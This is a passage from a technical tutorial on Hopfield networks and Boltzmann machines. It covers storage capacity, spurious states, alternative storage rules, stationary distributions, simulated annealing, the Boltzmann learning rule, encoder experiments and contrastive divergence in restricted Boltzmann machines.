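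Hopfield concluded that a network can store about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe. His units took the values 0 and 1 with thresholds of zero, which doubles the variance of the crosstalk relative to the signal. For units with values −1 and +1, the same estimate predicts that about 95% of patterns would be free of errors when ten patterns are stored. His figure is therefore close to the theoretical limit of 0.138N but applies to a slightly different network.

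The exact sizes of the weights mattered little. When Hopfield replaced every weight by its sign, a network storing 9 patterns made about as many errors as the ordinary network storing 12.

### How many patterns fit

The capacity of a network depends on what counts as successful recall. In *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, McEliece and colleagues (1987) required exact recall from a corrupted starting state. They proved that the network can store at most about N/(2 ln N) random patterns if most of them must be recoverable, and about N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be.

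A rough calculation shows where the logarithms come from. The probability that crosstalk overturns the signal at a given unit falls roughly as e^(−N/2p). For one pattern to be free of errors, this probability must be below about 1/N, since any of the N units could fail. Setting e^(−N/2p) equal to 1/N gives p = N/(2 ln N). For every pattern to be free of errors, none of the pN stored values may fail, so the probability must be near 1/N², which halves the number of patterns the network can store.

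These results leave open how many units can be wrong in the starting state if the network is still to recover the stored pattern. The effects of randomly chosen errors tend to cancel, but a carefully chosen set could do more harm. Komlós and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, addressed both random and arbitrary errors, and proved that with fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns, each pattern is surrounded by a domain of attraction.

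In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) found that the network can store up to about 0.138N patterns if a small fraction of errors is allowed.

| What counts as success | Capacity | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall of every pattern | N/(4 ln N) | 5 | 271 |
| Exact recall of most patterns | N/(2 ln N) | 11 | 543 |
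| Recall with at most about 1.5% of units wrong | 0.138N | 14 | 1,380 |

The formulas describe very large networks, so the values for 100 units are only rough estimates. The gap between exact and approximate recall widens as networks grow. For 0.05N stored patterns, the formula of Amit and colleagues gives about four wrong units per million. A network of 1,000 units would almost always recall a pattern perfectly, while one with ten million units would get about 40 units wrong, which would hardly matter for most purposes.

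### Where 0.138 comes from

The estimate based on random crosstalk assumes the network stays at the stored pattern, but once a few units flip, they change the inputs to all the others. The calculation therefore has to find a state consistent with the crosstalk it produces. *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, derives the result in a few steps. Here α = p/N, and we assume the network has settled at overlap m with pattern 1.

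1. The signal at each unit now has size m instead of 1, because some units are wrong.
2. The crosstalk is approximately Gaussian with variance αr. The factor r allows for feedback, and without feedback it would be 1.
3. Each unit takes the sign of its signal plus its crosstalk. Averaging over all units gives m = erf(m/√(2αr)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the signal grows relative to the noise.
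4. Feedback makes the crosstalk larger. If the state happens to overlap slightly with pattern 2, every unit gets a small push towards pattern 2. Units whose inputs were close to zero give way, which increases the overlap and therefore the push. If each round returns a fraction C of the overlap before it, the total grows by a factor of 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C), so r = 1/(1 − C)². The value of C depends on how many units have inputs close to zero.

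Writing x for m/√(2αr), which compares the signal with the noise, reduces these conditions to a single equation:

α = ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²)]².

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.138 near x = 1.5. At higher loads, the only solution is m = 0, so no state close to the pattern is consistent with its own crosstalk.

At the limit, m is 0.967, so about 1.5% of the units are wrong, and feedback has raised the variance of the crosstalk by about half. Without feedback, r would stay at 1, and a solution with m above zero would exist up to about 0.64N patterns. Most of the lost capacity therefore comes from errors that make other errors more likely.

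Memory is also lost suddenly at the limit. The solution with m near 1 disappears while recall is still almost perfect, instead of m falling gradually towards zero. In simulations reported in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), the same three physicists found that some overlap with the patterns remained above the limit, but with too many errors for useful recall.

Amit and colleagues obtained 0.138 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials that analyses many copies of a system at once. They assumed that all the copies behave alike, although they knew this assumption fails when updates have no randomness. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, reports that dropping the assumption changes the value only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. He also surveys lower bounds, which reach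 0.113 for one definition of the energy well around a pattern and 0.08 for a stricter one.

Adding patterns beyond the limit ruins old and new memories alike. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none of them was stable. He could still usually tell a stored pattern from a new one, because more units flipped at first when the starting state was unfamiliar. He also found that the network could keep storing new patterns, retaining recent ones and losing old ones, if he limited each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3, before any scaling by 1/N, and discarded any change that would take a weight outside that range.

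### Mixture states and spin-glass states

The majority vote in the eight-unit example is a mixture state, a spurious state that combines several stored patterns. Mixtures also form when the patterns are random. The majority vote of three random patterns agrees with each of them at about three quarters of the units, an overlap of 1/2. Dehghani gives its energy as approximately −3N/8, which is higher than the −N/2 of a stored pattern, but the mixture can still be a local minimum.

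Such mixtures can greatly outnumber the memories. A mixture can include each of its three patterns either as itself or as its mirror image, so every group of three patterns has eight mixtures. A network of 1,000 units with 20 patterns has 40 intended states, counting mirror images, and 9,120 possible mixtures of three.

According to Amit and colleagues, mixtures of three patterns are stable only when the network stores fewer than about 0.03N patterns. Storing more patterns therefore removes this kind of false memory, because stronger crosstalk eliminates the shallower minima. Random updates can also remove mixtures. For a network with a fixed number of patterns, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) reports that mixtures become stable only below 0.46 of the critical temperature. With the weights used here, only the stored patterns and their mirror images are stable when β is between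 1 and about 2.2. Below β = 1, random flipping destroys the memories as well.

The network also has spin-glass states, which have no substantial overlap with any single pattern and are named after magnetic materials whose atoms freeze into disordered arrangements. In the theory of Amit and colleagues, these states exist at every load, and between 0.051N and 0.138N patterns they have lower energy than the memories. Deterministic recall still works in that range because a network that starts inside a pattern's basin cannot reach the lower-energy states. Below 0.051N, the stored patterns have the lowest energy.

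### What other storage rules cost

If the patterns to be stored are known in advance, it is possible to calculate weights that remove crosstalk entirely. Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus showed in *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks* that in most cases the weights can be chosen so that a given set of states is guaranteed to be stable. Their approach leads to the pseudo-inverse rule:

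J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μν ξ_i^μ (C⁻¹)_μν ξ_j^ν,

where C is now the table of overlaps between patterns, C_μν = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ ξ_i^ν. If the patterns are orthogonal, C has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to the Hebbian rule. Otherwise, multiplying by its inverse cancels the overlaps. The rule works for any linearly independent patterns, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, and the number of such patterns can approach N. The weights remain symmetric, so the descent proof still applies.

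In the eight-unit example, the input to unit 1 at pattern 1 rises from −3/8 to +5/16, and all three patterns become stable. The majority vote becomes unstable because units 1, 2 and 3 each have the opposite sign to their input there. Whichever of them updates first flips, and this takes the network to one of the three stored patterns.

Using C⁻¹ makes the rule non-local. Every entry of C⁻¹ can depend on every pattern at every unit, so the weight between two units no longer depends only on those two units' values. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* that storing one more pattern also means recalculating all the weights.

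Perceptron-style learning preserves more of the locality by correcting errors one at a time. It treats each unit as a perceptron, a simple classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. If the input to unit i is zero or has the wrong sign when the network is at stored pattern μ, the rule adds ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ/N to each incoming weight J_ij. It cycles through the patterns until every unit is correct at every pattern. If suitable weights exist, the number of corrections is guaranteed to be finite, so the weights converge.

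For unit 1 in the example, four corrections are enough. They raise the weights it receives from units 2 and 3 from 1/8 to 3/8, with no net change to its other weights. Each correction uses only the values of two units and the input to one of them. But the patterns must be available for several passes, and the corrections may make J_ij and J_ji unequal. The patterns may therefore be stable without any guarantee that the network settles from other starting states.

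A pattern that is stable by only a very small margin may have a tiny basin. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, proposed ensuring large basins by finding the weights that maximize the smallest margin ξ_i^μ h_i.

Elizabeth Gardner calculated the maximum number of patterns that any choice of pairwise weights could store. She considered all possible weights and measured how many of them make a given set of patterns stable. For random patterns, the limit is p = 2N, which *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) compares with 0.14N for the Hebbian rule. Mézard (1989) rederived her result without the replica method in *The space of interactions in neural networks*.

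Gardner's limit concerns fixed points and does not require symmetric weights. As the number of patterns approaches 2N, the smallest margins shrink to zero, so the patterns may be stable but not recoverable from damaged versions. *Dynamical stability for dense patterns* (2025) contrasts Gardner's way of counting fixed points with the Hebbian approach, which relies on an energy function.

The limit of 2N applies to patterns with equal numbers of +1 and −1 on average. Gardner (1987) found that it rises if all the patterns are biased towards the same value, which also makes them correlated. Sparse coding makes use of this. Only a small fraction a of the units is active in each pattern, with active units at 1 and the rest at 0, and the rule subtracts the average activity before multiplying:

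J_ij ∝ Σ_μ (ξ_i^μ − a)(ξ_j^μ − a).

This rule is still local. As patterns become sparser, they share fewer active units and interfere with each other less. Treves and Rolls (1991) found that capacity grows as 1/(a ln(1/a)). For very small a, a standard estimate of capacity is N/(2a ln(1/a)). This gives about 11N patterns at a = 0.01, but the estimate is not accurate at that level of activity.

Part of this gain comes from storing less information in each pattern. With 1% of units active, a pattern contains about 0.08 bits per unit, compared with 1 bit for an unbiased pattern. The network also needs thresholds or inhibition to keep activity low, and the data must be sparse or converted to a sparse form. Changing the energy function so that energy falls more steeply as the network's state nears a stored pattern also raises capacity, but the network then no longer uses simple pairwise weights.

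### When merging is useful

In the eight-unit example, merging destroyed the memories. But if the three patterns had been noisy copies of one original, the majority vote would have been a good guess at the original. Several groups have studied Hebbian networks as systems that can extract what their stored examples have in common.

Suppose someone makes M examples of a hidden pattern, called a prototype or archetype, by flipping each unit with probability ε. The product of two units' values in an example is, on average, (1 − 2ε)² times their product in the prototype. The M examples therefore contribute as much to the weights as M(1 − 2ε)² copies of the prototype, even though the prototype itself was never stored. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) reports an experiment with 20 prototypes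 and 100 examples of each, at ε = 0.2, in a network of 256 units. Each prototype had the strength of 36 copies. The 2,000 stored examples far exceeded the network's capacity of about 35 patterns, and none was stable, but the network had stable states at prototypes.

The strength of the archetypes also determines how many of them the network can store. Stojnic calculated this capacity as a function of the number and quality of the examples. His results closely matched simulations with about 1,000 units at every level of correlation between examples, whereas earlier approximations had worked well only for weakly correlated examples.

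Removing crosstalk can be a disadvantage when the goal is to recover an archetype from noisy examples. The pseudo-inverse rule gives every example its own attractor, as it did in the eight-unit network, and so stores the noise along with the archetype. Benedetti and colleagues replaced the measured overlaps in C with those expected from how the examples were generated. Their network then had stable states closer to the archetype than to any example. Some of these states were equally close to all the examples, some were closer to one example than to the rest, and others were close to all but one. Each weight depends only on the values of its own two units, but using the rule requires knowing which examples belong together and how similar they should be.

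Examples can also share features without being copies of one archetype. Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*. They built each example by summing D hidden features, each multiplied by a random coefficient, and taking the sign of the sum at each unit. They stored the examples with the ordinary Hebbian rule and steadily increased their number.

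With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves. As more were added, it became overloaded, and its attractors were unrelated to either the examples or the hidden features. But if D was below about 0.138N, adding even more examples turned the features into attractors. With a very large number of examples, the random coefficients average out, and the weights become proportional to those the Hebbian rule would give for the features themselves, so the usual capacity limit applies to the features.

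Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, found that in networks of 32,000 units, adding more data after the features had become attractors made the stored examples stable again. It also stabilized new examples that combined the same features but had not been used to set the weights. Both kinds of example are mixtures of features, so once a network has learned the features, its spurious states are the states that represent the data. The number of features for which this works grows in proportion to N if each example combines only a few, but only in proportion to √N if each combines all of them.

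Kalaj and colleagues tested the stability of each feature or example by starting the network there. From a random start, the network is very likely to end in a spin-glass state instead, and they know of no way to find the features without some information about them. So theory can correctly predict that an attractor exists without providing a practical way to reach it.

Similar effects occur in dense associative memories, later Hopfield-style networks with steeper energies. *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models* (2026) reports that if the data have a family-tree structure, the ancestors of the stored patterns can become stable. How general these memories are depends on the number of correlated patterns and the steepness of the energy. A qualitative test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, showed stable stages between memorising individual items and generalising.

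Since prototypes and useless spurious states are both stable, stability alone can't tell them apart. McAlister and colleagues instead used the sorted list of the units' individual energies, which measure how firmly each unit is held in place. They trained simple classifiers on the lists from ten networks and tested them on 100 others. The classifiers often outperformed an older method that compared only the most and least stable units, and they still worked on networks that had stored very different data.

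## The Boltzmann machine and its stationary distribution

A Hopfield network with random updates cannot serve as a permanent memory, because its state eventually stops depending on where it started. This is an advantage in a Boltzmann machine, which uses the same randomness to search for the best interpretation of data. Its visible units represent the data, such as the pixels of an image, and its hidden units represent the interpretation. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, point out that a memory should fall into the nearest minimum, whereas a network searching for the best interpretation has to escape from poor ones.

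### The random update

At each step the machine picks a unit i at random, computes its input h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j, and sets the unit to +1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−2βh_i))

and to −1 otherwise, whatever its value was before. With βh_i = 0 the choice is a fair coin toss. With βh_i = 1 the unit follows its input 88% of the time, and with βh_i = 2, 98% of the time. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes Hopfield's.

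This rule satisfies detailed balance with respect to P(s) = e^(−βE(s))/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−βE(s)) over all 2^N states. We can check this by comparing two states that differ only at unit i.

1. With symmetric weights, the part of the energy that involves unit i is −s_i h_i. Call the rest R. The probability of the first state is then proportional to e^(βs_i h_i) e^(−βR).
2. The chance of moving to the second state is 1/N, for picking unit i, times e^(−βs_i h_i)/(e^(βh_i) + e^(−βh_i)), for giving it the opposite value.
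3. In the product of these two quantities, the factors e^(βs_i h_i) and e^(−βs_i h_i) cancel. What remains does not contain s_i, so it is the same for the reverse move.

Each transition therefore happens as often as its reverse, and P is a stationary distribution. The formula gives the relative probability of any two states, because Z cancels. Computing the probability of a single state requires Z, which is impractical to compute for a large network.

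### Why every start leads to the same distribution

So far we have shown only that the updates preserve P. To show that the machine approaches P from any starting state, we consider a block of N updates.

1. The machine can get from any state to any other within one block, by picking each unit once and giving it the required value. No single update in that sequence has probability zero, as long as β and the weights are finite.
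2. There is therefore some number δ above zero such that, after a block, the probability of each state s is at least δP(s), wherever the block began.
3. This means that we can treat a block as a lottery. With probability δ, it draws the new state from P itself. Otherwise it draws from some other distribution, which may depend on the start.
4. After a draw from P, the distribution stays at P, because P is stationary.
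5. The chance that k blocks pass without such a draw is (1 − δ)^k, which tends to zero.

The same argument works for any finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other, provided that the chain is not periodic. A machine that always flipped the unit it picked would be periodic. Its number of positive units would alternate between odd and even, so half the states would be impossible after any fixed number of steps. A Boltzmann machine avoids this because an update can leave a unit unchanged.

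Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, illustrates the stationary distribution with a huge collection of identical machines, each making its own random choices, in which the fraction of machines in each state stops changing.

### What each assumption contributes

The network converges to a stationary distribution even when J_ij and J_ji differ, because every update still has a positive probability and the proof works for whatever distribution is stationary. The earlier two-unit network with J_12 = +1 and J_21 = −1, which cycled through four states forever, also converges in this sense when its updates are random. At β = 1, each update moves it forward around the cycle with probability 0.44 and backward with probability 0.06. It keeps cycling, but its position becomes unpredictable, and the probability of each state tends to one quarter.

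The formula e^(−βE) depends on the weights being symmetric. Suppose unit 1 tends to copy unit 2, with J_12 = 1, while unit 2 ignores unit 1, with J_21 = 0. At β = 1 the two units agree 69% of the time in the long run, whereas the formula would give 73%. Ackley and colleagues remark that it is easy to write down an energy for an asymmetric network, but that this energy does not govern the network's behavior.

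The formula also depends on updating one unit at a time. Suppose two units are connected by a symmetric weight of 1 and both update simultaneously, each responding to the other's old value. The machine still converges, but every state has a probability of one quarter, so the units are uncorrelated despite the positive weight.

The order of the updates matters much less. Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, proved convergence to the same distribution for any order, fixed or irregular, as long as every unit keeps being updated. They called the method the Gibbs sampler and used it to restore damaged images, with one unit for each pixel and one for each possible edge between pixels.

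### Two units and three weights

Suppose two units have J_12 = J_21 = w, with β = 1. The energy is −w when they agree and +w when they disagree. At w = 1, each agreeing state has probability 0.44 and each disagreeing state 0.06.

We can find the speed of convergence by starting the machine at (+1, +1). Both units have an input of w, so each update switches the chosen unit to −1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(2w)), and the first change takes 1 + e^(2w) updates on average. The units then disagree for a short time before the machine moves to (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability.

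The difference between the probabilities of the two agreeing states starts at 1, and each update removes a fraction 1/(1 + e^(2w)) of it. No other part of the error shrinks more slowly, so the relaxation time, defined as one divided by this fraction, is exactly 1 + e^(2w). In this example, the δ of the convergence proof has the same value as the fraction, but for a block of two updates.

| Weight w | Each agreeing state | Each disagreeing state | Relaxation time in updates |
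|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.49998 | 0.00002 | 22,000 |
| 10 | almost 0.5 | 0.000000001 | 485 million |

The same theorem applies to all three machines. It also applies at w = 20, where a computer making a million updates per second would need about 7,500 years for one relaxation time. It stops applying only when the weight is infinite and the machine can no longer move between the two agreeing states.

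Some properties converge much faster than the full distribution. For any starting state and weight, the probability that the two units agree reaches its stationary value after a single update, because the updated unit matches the other with the correct probability. But if the units start in agreement at w = 10, it takes 485 million updates before the distribution no longer depends on which agreeing state they started in. Measuring only agreement would not reveal this slow convergence.

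### Simulated annealing

A low temperature (high β) strongly favors low-energy states but makes equilibrium slow to reach, and a high temperature does the reverse. Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. The name comes from the slow cooling of materials, and Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi applied the idea to optimization problems in 1983. At high temperatures, small energy differences have little effect, and the network finds a broad region of low energy. As the temperature falls, finer differences begin to affect which states it occupies within that region. Ackley and colleagues expected the method to fail when the best state lies in a deep, narrow and isolated minimum, because the network's behavior at high temperature gives no indication of where that minimum is.

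Starting hot helps the two-unit machine a great deal. At infinite temperature all four states are equally likely, and from that distribution one update at any weight w gives exactly the stationary distribution for that weight. This works because the two agreeing states have equal energy. If one had slightly lower energy, the machine would have to shift probability to it while cooling, before transitions between the two became too slow.

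Geman and Geman proved that, with sufficiently slow cooling, the distribution converges to the uniform distribution over the lowest-energy states. It is enough that the updates keep covering all the units at regular intervals and that the temperature T = 1/β falls to zero while staying above NΔ/log t, where t is the number of updates and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest energies. A single run need not stay in the lowest-energy states, because convergence in probability allows occasional departures at any later time.

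They also explained why this schedule is impractical. With 20,000 units and Δ = 1, reaching T = 0.5 would take e^40,000 updates. In their own restorations, they cooled from about T = 4 to T = 0.5 in 300 to 1,000 sweeps through the image. The results were good, but the theorem does not cover cooling that fast.

The logarithm comes from the chance of escaping a local minimum, which is roughly e^(−d/T) per update if escaping means climbing an energy d. Under the schedule T = c/log(1 + t), this expression equals (1 + t)^(−d/c). The sum of these chances over all future updates is infinite if c is at least d and finite if c is smaller, in which case the machine may stay trapped forever. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) proves that annealing with this schedule converges if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one.

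This can be far less demanding than Geman and Geman's condition. The earlier four-unit network only has to climb from energy −2 to 0 to leave its false minimum, so c = 2 is enough, and the schedule reaches T = 0.5 after 54 updates. For the same network NΔ is 64, so Geman and Geman's schedule would need e^128 updates, about 4 × 10^55, to reach that temperature. But the depth of a large network's deepest false minimum is usually unknown and may grow with the size of the network. The required time is exponential in that depth, so the smaller constant doesn't make the guarantee practical in general.

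### Deriving the learning rule

Up to this point the weights were given. Learning adjusts them until the patterns that the machine produces on its visible units, when it runs freely, occur as often as they do in the data. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch by

G = Σ_v P_data(v) ln [P_data(v)/P(v)],

where v is a pattern on the visible units. G is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The data's own distribution is fixed, so lowering G is the same as raising the average of ln P(v) over the data.

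To find P(v), add up the probabilities of all the states that have v on the visible units and any arrangement h on the hidden ones:

ln P(v) = ln Σ_h e^(−βE(v,h)) − ln Z.

Both terms are logarithms of sums of e^(−βE). Changing J_ij changes −βE at the rate βs_i s_j, and differentiating the logarithm of such a sum gives the average of that rate, weighted by each state's share of the sum. In the first term the average covers only states that contain v. It is what the machine would show at equilibrium with its visible units clamped, meaning held fixed, at v. In the second term the average covers all states, so it is what the machine would show when running freely. Averaging over the data and taking a small step of size η uphill gives

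ΔJ_ij = η(⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_model).

The first average is the correlation between the two units when the data fix the visible units, and the second is their correlation when the visible units are free. Thresholds follow the same rule, up to sign, with s_i in place of s_i s_j. In the 1985 version, units are 0 or 1, so each average is the fraction of the time both units are on.

The learning rule is local, although it improves a measure that depends on every weight. It adjusts each connection using only the behaviour of its two units at equilibrium, which reflects the influence of all the other weights. Earlier attempts to train networks with hidden units had failed because it seemed impossible to tell which connection was responsible for a mistake. Backpropagation, the usual way to train networks today, sends error signals backwards through the network in a separate pass. Hinton considers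 that pass biologically implausible, but says Boltzmann machines are too slow.

### The Hebbian half and the correcting half

Suppose the machine has no hidden units, all its weights are zero, and its data are p patterns. Its units are then independent, so the model correlations are zero, and the first learning step is

ΔJ_ij = (η/p) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ.

With η = p/N, these are the weights of the Hebbian rule. Hopfield's storage formula is therefore the first step of Boltzmann learning, taken while the machine's own correlations are still zero. Hinton describes the two halves of the learning rule as a wake phase, which strengthens connections between units that are active together in response to data, and a sleep phase, which weakens connections between units that are active together when the network is "dreaming".

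In the eight-unit example from the previous section, the majority vote (energy −5.25) displaced the three stored patterns (−4.5 each). The second half of the learning rule corrects this kind of error. If β is large, a machine with those Hebbian weights spends nearly all its time in the majority vote or its mirror image. Units 1 and 2 have opposite values in both states, so their model correlation is close to −1, while their correlation in the three patterns is +1/3. The learning rule therefore raises the weight between them.

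One step with η = 0.1, applied to every connection, raises the energy of the majority vote to −3.85 and that of each stored pattern only to −4.3. All three patterns are now stable and the majority vote is not. The pseudo-inverse rule achieved the same result but was not local. Here, the correction subtracts the correlations the machine produces when it runs, so each connection needs only the states of its own two units. However, the machine has to reach equilibrium, or come close to it, before every step.

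Learning stops when the two sets of correlations match, which may never happen. In the two-unit machine with β = 1, the model correlation is tanh w, which is below 1 for every finite weight. If the two units always agree in the data, w keeps growing forever. For small steps, e^(2w) grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the relaxation time. The machine therefore becomes harder to sample as it learns, which also happens in restricted Boltzmann machines.

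Ackley and colleagues identified this problem in its general form. A pattern that never occurs in the data should have probability zero, which requires infinite energy and therefore infinite weights. To avoid this, they corrupted the data slightly by flipping units at random, so that every pattern had some chance of occurring. If each unit in the two-unit example flips with probability 0.05, the data correlation falls to 0.81, and learning stops at w = 1.13 with a relaxation time of about 10 updates. They wrote that the technique worked quite well but they were not entirely satisfied with it.

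### One optimum or several

Without hidden units, G is convex in the weights. This is because ln P(s) is the sum of −βE, which is linear in the weights, and −ln Z, which is concave because its second derivatives are minus the variances and covariances of the products s_i s_j. Learning with small enough steps and accurate correlations therefore approaches the best possible weights from any starting point. If some patterns never occur, the best weights may be infinite, as when two units always agree.

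The single optimum can still be a poor model of the data. Suppose three visible units always have an even number at +1, and the four allowed patterns are equally common. Each unit is +1 half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so the learning rule leaves all weights at zero. The trained machine gives half its probability to forbidden patterns, and no pairwise machine without hidden units can do better. Ackley and colleagues use this kind of constraint to explain why hidden units are needed. A separate article, also titled *Boltzmann Machines*, describes another option, in which the energy includes products of three units and the learning rule compares averages of s_i s_j s_k.

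With hidden units, the first term of ln P(v) is also a logarithm of a sum and curves upwards, so the total can have several peaks. Some of these are harmless, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the distribution. Others are worse solutions in which the hidden units represent the data inefficiently, and the weights cannot leave them by small uphill steps. Ackley and colleagues noted that errors in the measured correlations sometimes move the weights in the wrong direction, which can help them escape these peaks.

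### The encoder experiments

Ackley and colleagues tested the rule on a problem whose best solution is known but not easy to find. Two groups of visible units are connected to each other only through a smaller group of hidden units. In every training pattern, one unit in the first group is on, and so is the matching unit in the second. To reproduce these patterns, the machine has to learn a code in which the states of the hidden units identify the active unit, and both groups have to use the same code.

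The smallest version, called 4-2-4, had four units in each visible group and two hidden units, just enough for four codes. All weights started at zero. One learning cycle consisted of the following steps:

- **Clamped:** the machine settled twice with each of the four patterns on its visible units, after random changes that turned active units off with probability 0.15 and inactive ones on with probability 0.05.
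- **Free:** it settled the same number of times with nothing clamped.
- **Weight change:** each weight went up or down by a fixed step of 2, depending only on which correlation was larger.

Each settling began from random values and cooled from T = 20 to T = 10 over ten rounds, where a round gives each free unit one chance to update on average. The experimenters then assumed that the machine was at equilibrium and collected statistics for ten more rounds. The weights make this assumption plausible. One connection in a trained network had a weight of −30 for units with values 0 and 1. At T = 10, that corresponds to βJ = −0.75 in the notation used here, which is weaker than the easiest case in the table above. But a unit with several connections can receive a much stronger total input.

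The 4-2-4 machine found four different codes in all 250 tests, and kept them. It took a median of 110 cycles, and 1,810 in the slowest run. Each cycle involved about 1,900 unit updates, so a typical run needed about 210,000 updates to set 28 connections. Negative weights developed first and left only one unit active in each group. The hidden units then began to form codes, usually with some codes used twice and others not at all. Resolving these conflicts took the longest. When the machine ran freely, two visible units that shared a code tended to come on together, which did not happen in the data, so the second half of the learning rule pushed their codes apart.

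| Encoder | Tests | Result | Learning cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 250 | Four codes every time | Median 110, longest 1,810 |
| 4-3-4 | 200 | Four codes every time, each pair differing in at least two hidden units | Median 270, longest 1,090 |
| 8-3-8 | 20 | All eight codes in 16 tests, seven in the other 4 | Median 210 for seven codes, 1,570 for all eight |

The 8-3-8 results show the effect of local optima. Solutions with seven codes far outnumber those with eight, and their G is almost as good. Four runs still had only seven codes when they ended after 4,000 cycles. Ackley and colleagues concluded that the method suits problems with many acceptable solutions, where finding the best one is not essential.

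Spare capacity helped a 40-10-40 machine, which had nearly twice the minimum number of hidden units. When the experimenters clamped the first group after training, the machine filled in the second correctly 98.6% of the time. To get this accuracy, they had to spend twice as long at each temperature as during training and cool to half the final temperature used in training. Faster cooling produced more errors.

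## Restricted Boltzmann machines and the cost of reaching equilibrium

The encoder machines of the previous section had at most 90 units, and even they had to settle near equilibrium before each weight change. According to *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), this requirement is why general Boltzmann machines are rarely used for ordinary learning tasks. The restricted Boltzmann machine, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1986, avoids some of this settling by removing some of the connections between units.

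### Two layers

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer and a hidden layer, and every connection joins a unit in one layer to a unit in the other. With i for visible units and a for hidden ones, its energy is

E = −Σ J_ia s_i s_a − Σ b_i s_i − Σ c_a s_a,

where the biases b_i and c_a are constants added to each unit's input (thresholds with the sign reversed). The machine updates one whole layer at a time. A round has two steps:

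1. Each hidden unit computes its input from the visible units, h_a = c_a + Σ_i J_ia s_i, and takes a new value by the Boltzmann machine's usual random rule.
2. Each visible unit does the same with the new hidden values.

In the earlier two-unit example, simultaneous updates produced a stationary distribution that didn't follow e^(−βE), because each unit responded to the other's old value. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, no unit responds to another in its own layer, so updating a whole layer at once has the same effect as updating its units one by one, and the distribution proportional to e^(−βE) remains stationary.

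This design simplifies half of the learning rule. When an example fixes the visible units, the hidden units are independent and the average of s_a is exactly tanh(βh_a), so the data correlations can be computed without waiting for the machine to settle. The model correlations still require the machine to reach equilibrium with no units clamped.

### A Hopfield network with its patterns in the weights

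Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2011), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, studied a version whose hidden units take any real value. There is one hidden unit z_μ for each of p patterns, and its weights to the N visible units are the pattern divided by √N:

E(s, z) = ½ Σ_μ z_μ² − (1/√N) Σ_iμ ξ_i^μ s_i z_μ.

For a fixed visible state, z_μ has a Gaussian distribution centred on √N m^μ, where m^μ is the overlap with pattern μ. Each hidden unit is thus a noisy gauge of how well the visible state matches one pattern. To find the probability of the visible state alone, we integrate over the hidden values with the identity

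∫ e^(−β(z²/2 − az)) dz = √(2π/β) e^(βa²/2).

Setting a = √N m^μ for each hidden unit gives P(s) ∝ exp[(βN/2) Σ_μ (m^μ)²]. The Hopfield energy with Hebbian weights is −(N/2) Σ_μ (m^μ)² plus a constant, so P(s) is exactly the distribution of a Hopfield network with random updates.

The equivalence is between distributions, not individual runs. Barra and colleagues also simulated a machine with 1,000 visible units and between 50 and 200 patterns, starting each run at a stored pattern. At β = 0.5 the machine lost the pattern every time. At higher β it kept the pattern as long as the number of patterns was below roughly the limit that Hopfield theory predicts, which is about 60 at β = 2 and 140 at β = 10. As in any Hopfield network with random updates, this recall lasts only while the machine is far from equilibrium.

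### Contrastive divergence

In 2002 Hinton proposed a cheap substitute for the model correlations, called contrastive divergence. One weight change with k rounds works as follows:

1. Set the visible units to a training example, sample the hidden units, and record the product s_i s_a for every connection.
2. Run k rounds of alternating updates from there.
3. Record the products again.
4. Average both sets of products over a batch of examples, and change each weight by η times the first average minus the second.

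The exact rule subtracts the correlations at equilibrium, whereas contrastive divergence subtracts the correlations after k rounds of sampling that start from the data. The two agree if k is well above the mixing time. They also agree if the machine's distribution already equals that of the data, because the chain then starts at equilibrium and stays there. Otherwise they generally differ.

Suppose a machine has one visible and one hidden unit, with J = 3 and β = 1, and learns only the visible bias b, starting from zero. In the data, the visible unit is +1 in 70% of examples, so its average is 0.4. The machine's average is tanh b, which is zero at first, so the exact gradient is 0.4. Contrastive divergence starts its chain at the data, and one round multiplies the average of 0.4 by tanh² 3, or 0.990. It estimates the gradient as the difference between the data's average and the chain's, which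 is 0.004, about 1% of the exact value. After ten rounds, the estimate is still only 9% of the exact value. A chain that starts at the data and hardly moves will reproduce the data's proportions, whatever the machine's proportions are.

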